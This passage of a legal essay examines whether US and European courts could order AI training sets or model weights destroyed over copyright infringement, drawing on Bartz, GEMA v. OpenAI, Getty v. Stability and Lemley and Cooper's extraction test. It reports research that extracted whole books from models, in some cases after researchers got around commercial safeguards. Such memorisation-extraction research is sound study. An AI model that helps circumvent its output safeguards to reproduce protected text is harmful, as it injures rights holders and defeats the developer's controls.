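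Anthropic has a sensible practical argument that the filter protects authors. If the company deleted the reference text, Claude might reproduce more of their sentences. But where Anthropic has bought the same book, it could use its own scans instead.

### Other lawsuits that need the files

Anthropic probably has to keep many of the files for now because they are evidence in other cases. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (2026) describes a group of suits by authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement, including one with 102 plaintiffs and 875 works. In October 2026 Anthropic asked the judge to pause the exchange of evidence on whether it had uploaded pieces of books to other people while downloading them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Even if the judge agrees, the parties will keep exchanging evidence about the downloads themselves.

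Music publishers are also suing Anthropic over song lyrics, some of which appear in the pirated books. In September 2025 a magistrate judge gave the company three days to produce the text and catalog data of both collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The order did not expressly tell Anthropic to preserve the original files, and no other public order seems to do so. But a litigant must keep likely evidence even without an order, and files at the center of several lawsuits clearly qualify.

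Section 2.2 leaves some room for dispute because it protects Anthropic's "existing" preservation obligation. The music publishers sued before the parties signed the agreement, but Gilbert sued afterward, in May 2026. Class counsel could argue that the section does not cover obligations from later suits like his. Anthropic would be unwise to act on that reading, because its promise to the class would be a poor excuse for destroying evidence in another author's case.

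Like the Times, Gilbert needs the evidence now but wants the infringing material destroyed eventually, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) presented destruction as relief "beyond the money". Alsup's ruling contains a straightforward general case for deletion, though the Guild did not make it. Part of what Anthropic did wrong was to keep the books, so paying damages alone would have left it with a library it had no right to build.

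Edward Lee, a law professor who runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World, has warned that early deletion can remove evidence that authors need. In a group of cases against Meta, for example, a magistrate judge ordered the company in October 2026 to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that had since been deleted (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). When such files no longer exist, authors have to rely much more on the company's own account of the files' origin and contents.

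The preservation exception reduces this risk for the authors suing Anthropic, but it could delay the destruction for years. Anthropic may have to keep the files until the last opt-out suit ends, and the agreement sets no deadline for destroying them after that.

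## Whether a court could order a trained model deleted, and whether it should

*Bartz* left open whether copyright law allows a court to order a trained model destroyed over its owner's objection. In 2024 a law professor argued in The Conversation that it does, comparing ChatGPT to pirated vinyl records. If a record label wins a case against a counterfeiter, Section 503(b) allows the court to order the destruction of both the unsold records and the master disks used to press them. A model might resemble the pirated record, because it contains copies of articles, or the master disk, because it can produce them.

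The professor still thought it "extremely unlikely" that a court would order ChatGPT destroyed. In the professor's view, a court can order destruction only if doing so would not prevent lawful activities and nothing else could prevent infringement. OpenAI could probably retrain its models or add safeguards instead. Neither condition appears in the text of section 503(b), so the Times could argue that they are only factors for a judge to weigh. A judge who applied the *eBay* test would probably weigh much the same factors.

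### The model as an infringing copy

The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with a machine. A drive that holds a model's weights is a material object, so the dispute is over whether the weights contain any particular work. In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about different models.

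The Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It found that song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", in Taylor Wessing's (2025) translation, and could be extracted without deceptive prompts. The court saw no need to settle how memorization works in detail. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

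It is unclear whether GEMA asked for destruction, but it probably did not. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) cites the case as an example of plaintiffs seeking it. But the court should have either granted or dismissed such a request. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the court dismissed only a claim over the artists' personality rights, and summaries of the judgment mention no destruction order.

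In the London case, Getty Images argued that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy into the UK in the form of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Justice Smith disagreed, writing that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Reports of the case do not mention a request for destruction, and her finding left no infringing copy that she could have ordered destroyed.

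Both losing sides appealed. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and its case was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026). Getty won permission to argue that an "infringing copy" does not have to be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) announced the Court of Appeal hearing.

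Neither ruling binds an American judge. The Munich case is closer to the Times's case because it concerned text in OpenAI's models, including GPT-4.

On July 31, 2026, the Munich court went further in a second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno. It again found that models contained the works, in this case the music of six songs. GEMA had used between four and 176 prompts per song, SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reported. The court prohibited Suno from storing the songs in its models and from offering in Germany the model trained on them, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026). The ruling comes close to banning the model from the country, but it does not order the model's deletion, which GEMA had not sought. Suno can still appeal.

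The EU's highest court may not resolve the matter soon. In a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the court not to answer two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

In the United States, Lemley and Cooper knew of no court that had decided the question by late August 2026. Judges had rejected only a cruder theory, that a model is automatically an infringing "derivative work" of everything in its training set. The US Copyright Office considers anything the weights contain to be a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case for this.

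### How easily the work comes out

Lemley, a Stanford law professor, and Cooper, a Yale computer scientist, predict that American courts will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley has defended AI companies in several of these lawsuits, including *Bartz*, but was not working for any clients as of July 2026. The test doesn't especially favor his former clients, since it would make some models infringing copies of some books unless a defense applied.

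Lemley and Cooper's clearest example is Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download. Given a short piece of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The match was 99.2%, and many of the differences were American spellings in place of British ones. The same prompt gave the same result each time. Throughout the book, when the researchers supplied 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), the model had more than a 95% chance of continuing with the next 50 exactly. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably treat this as a stored copy, even though nobody can point to the weights that hold it.

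If the book's copyright owner sued Meta and defeated its fair use defense, a destruction order could therefore cover all the model's weights and every copy Meta holds. A court could not have only the Harry Potter portion deleted. The order would not automatically bind other people who had downloaded the model, although each download might be another infringing copy.

The result would be different for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta. Meta trained the same model on it, but the researchers could not extract the text. Under their test, Kadrey could not have the model destroyed as a copy of his book. Llama 2 70B memorized much less of the first Harry Potter book than Llama 3.1 did, so that book's copyright owner would need separate evidence for each model.

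The harder example is a work that the model outputs only once in 1,000 tries. The model has memorized it in the technical sense, because coincidence cannot explain that rate. In related experiments, the chance of a model producing a given 50-token passage that it had never trained on was at most about 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is ten trillion times lower.

Lemley and Cooper nevertheless think the model probably contains no copy in the legal sense. They reason that the other 999 answers are not stored ready-made in the weights, so it would be odd to say that the one infringing answer is. They compare this to *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates planets as players arrive. A court would be unlikely to find that every possible planet was already stored in the game.

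On this view, a destruction order based on the first class in section 503(b) could not cover the weights, but it could cover an infringing copy in the training set or a saved output that reproduced the work. However, a passage with a probability of 1 in 1,000 may still be far more likely than any alternative, and software set to choose the most likely text could then produce it reliably. Lemley and Cooper would treat that passage more like Harry Potter.

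This part of their argument is less convincing for a popular chatbot, because a million prompts of the relevant kind would produce about 1,000 copies. The test also makes a model's legal status depend on the state of research. If someone discovered an easier way to extract a book, an unchanged file of weights would become an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this, and would prefer infringement to be judged only by a model's outputs.

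### What commercial models reproduced

Llama is unusually easy to study because researchers can run its weights themselves. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share reproduced almost word for word | Researchers had to get around safeguards |
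|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, most of which Llama was known to have memorized. Most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less, though Claude reproduced almost all of two books. The study therefore shows that commercial models can hold whole books, but it doesn't show that they hold most books.

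Gemini and Grok would probably fail Lemley and Cooper's test for Harry Potter. Claude is a closer call, because a judge would have to decide whether getting around safeguards counts as "relatively little effort". GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% is a minimum for how much of the book its weights contain.

Safeguards could also support a separate defense that the copying is too trivial to infringe. Courts sometimes consider how observable the copied work is when they decide this. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy no user can practically reach might qualify as trivial, though they concede that this would extend existing doctrine. Fair use might also protect the copy inside the model, as Judge Alsup reasoned in *Bartz*.

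The test looks difficult for the Times to meet, given how little text OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts recovered. It would do better to focus on the articles that were easy to extract from the model. One such article would be enough to make the model an infringing copy, although a judge would be very reluctant to destroy GPT-4 over one article.

### The model as a device for making copies

The second class in section 503(b), articles by means of which copies may be reproduced, may suit the Times better because such an article does not have to be a copy itself. Read literally, this class includes a model that produces a news story once in 1,000 tries. The Times would not need to prove that the weights contain copies of its stories, but it would still have to prove that the copies the model makes infringe.

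This reading is too broad. A photocopier or a word processor can be used to reproduce a newspaper, and nobody thinks a court should destroy every device that could do so. The statute's examples are mostly things made to reproduce particular works. OpenAI could argue that "other articles" means similar things, and that a general-purpose model doesn't qualify.

A language model falls somewhere between a printing plate and a word processor. Lemley and Cooper observe that Microsoft Word can produce *Harry Potter* only if the user types in the whole book. Llama can do so from little more than the beginning. The comparison with a plate is plausible for a work the model reproduces readily but weak for one that takes thousands of attempts to extract. So the second route, too, may depend on ease of extraction, even though that test isn't in the statute.

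A court probably could order a model destroyed if the plaintiff proved that the particular model readily reproduced the plaintiff's work and the defendant lost on fair use. Persuading a judge to use that power would be harder.

### Removing only the infringing works

One compromise is to remove the plaintiff's works from the model and keep the rest. Developers can attempt this in three ways, but only retraining from scratch comes close to removing the works fully.

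| Method | What it removes | Cost | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The works' influence, if the developer finds every duplicate | Training the model again | Whether the new training set contains the works |
| Unlearning, which alters the existing weights | Some of the works' influence | Less computing, but possible damage to other abilities | Whether tests can still extract the works |
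| Output filtering | Nothing from the weights | Comparatively little | Whether the product blocks matching text |

Retraining a current frontier model would cost far more than Anthropic's restart in 2022 did. Retraining also works only if the developer cleans the data thoroughly, since other websites may have copied or quoted the same article, and duplicates make memorization more likely.

Unlearning avoids this expense, but researchers generally cannot tell which weights encode a given text. Lemley and Cooper describe removing information completely as very difficult and perhaps impossible. Removal is also hard to verify, because failing to extract a work doesn't prove that it is gone. Additional training can bring out text that earlier tests missed. Testing is slow, too. Cooper and other researchers used more than a year of processor time to check roughly 200 books, about 0.1% of the Books3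 collection, against Llama models.

Filtering is the most practical method for a product already in use, but Ahmed and colleagues got past the safeguards of two commercial systems. A filter that compares outputs with protected text also needs a copy of that text, which is why Anthropic's filter relied on LibGen files.

The Munich court recognized that developers cannot easily remove training data from a model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggested complying through filters, licenses and retraining of future versions. Filters might not satisfy an order to stop storing the lyrics, because they would affect only the outputs and leave the weights unchanged.

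### The case for deletion and the case against it

Supporters of deletion can argue that damages alone let a rich company treat infringement as a business expense. This argument is most persuasive for an author with one book, because even the maximum award for one work would not trouble OpenAI, while the threat of losing a model would. It is less persuasive for the Times, whose damages could run to billions of dollars. Deterrence also works best against conduct a company knows is unlawful. A developer that knowingly used pirate libraries deserves less sympathy than one that relied on a fair use argument that two federal judges and the Justice Department have accepted.

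Deletion would also take away the benefit of infringement. A company that pays damages and keeps its model may still gain far more than it paid. But most of the model's value comes from writing the plaintiff doesn't own and from the company's own engineering and computing. Section 504 provides a more precise remedy by letting a copyright owner claim the profits attributable to the infringement instead of statutory damages for each work. Calculating one newspaper's share of GPT-4's profits would be very difficult, but that does not justify destroying the model's entire value.

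The best argument for deletion is that it stops further copying. If the weights are an infringing copy, OpenAI makes another each time it loads the model onto a new server, and filtering the model's outputs would not prevent that copying. If only the outputs infringe, a good filter might be enough. The choice of remedy therefore depends heavily on which kind of infringement the Times proves. Deletion would do least for openly released models like Llama, because Meta cannot recall the downloads.

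Deletion, however, would waste the computing OpenAI had paid for. A judge might give this limited weight, since the company chose to train its models before any court had approved the practice. The harm to users is more serious. The Conversation's article put ChatGPT's audience at 100 million people a week in 2024, and those users were not responsible for copying the Times's archive.

Both objections are much weaker for a model that OpenAI has already replaced, and the active claims in the Times's case concern older models. Deleting a retired model would cause little loss, but it would also have little benefit, because hardly anyone would still be using it to produce copies and OpenAI would already have earned most of its profit from the model.

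Any one work makes up only a small share of a general-purpose model's training set, which is a strong reason not to delete the model. That reason would be much weaker for a specialized product built mainly from one owner's material. Ross Intelligence, for example, trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters's summaries of points of law. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defense, largely because Ross was developing a competing product. If a model of that kind still existed, destroying it would harm fewer third parties and waste less lawful work than destroying a general-purpose model.

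Deletion is also irreversible, which matters because appeals courts have not yet settled the law. A judge could postpone the order or have a third party hold the only remaining copy of the weights. The second option might count as an "other reasonable disposition" under section 503(b).

On balance, a court should not delete a widely used general-purpose model merely because it memorized some of a plaintiff's works. Deletion is easier to defend if the model readily reproduces long passages, the company cannot or will not prevent it, and money would not adequately compensate the copyright owner.

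### Lesser remedies

Damages are the simplest alternative, but they compensate for past copying and do not settle whether the company may keep using the model. A court could add a continuing royalty, which would allow that use in return for regular payments. This would protect the model's users and give the copyright owner a share of future income. Its main drawback is that the owner loses the right to refuse, which is a large part of what copyright is supposed to provide.

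Setting the price would be manageable with one newspaper but much harder with millions of authors. Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers could identify and license everyone whose work a model has memorized. The music industry has begun to provide some prices. Suno reached a licensing deal with Warner Music in November 2025, and GEMA launched a licensed collection of about 178,000 sound files for AI developers in July 2026.

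An injunction requiring filters would suit a case where only the outputs infringed. The judge could appoint an expert to test the product periodically and set penalties for failures. If the weights infringed, the judge could give the company a deadline to train a replacement without the plaintiff's works and then delete the old model. That may be less drastic than it sounds, because developers replace their models often. Ahmed and colleagues found that Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot by late November 2025, less than three months after they told the company of their results.

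Finally, a court could order training sets deleted and leave the models alone, much as the *Bartz* settlement did. This seems the most likely destruction order if the Times wins on training, because it avoids the argument over whether weights are copies, and an expert could check whether OpenAI had complied. OpenAI would then need to obtain the articles again, preferably by licensing them, before training another model on them.
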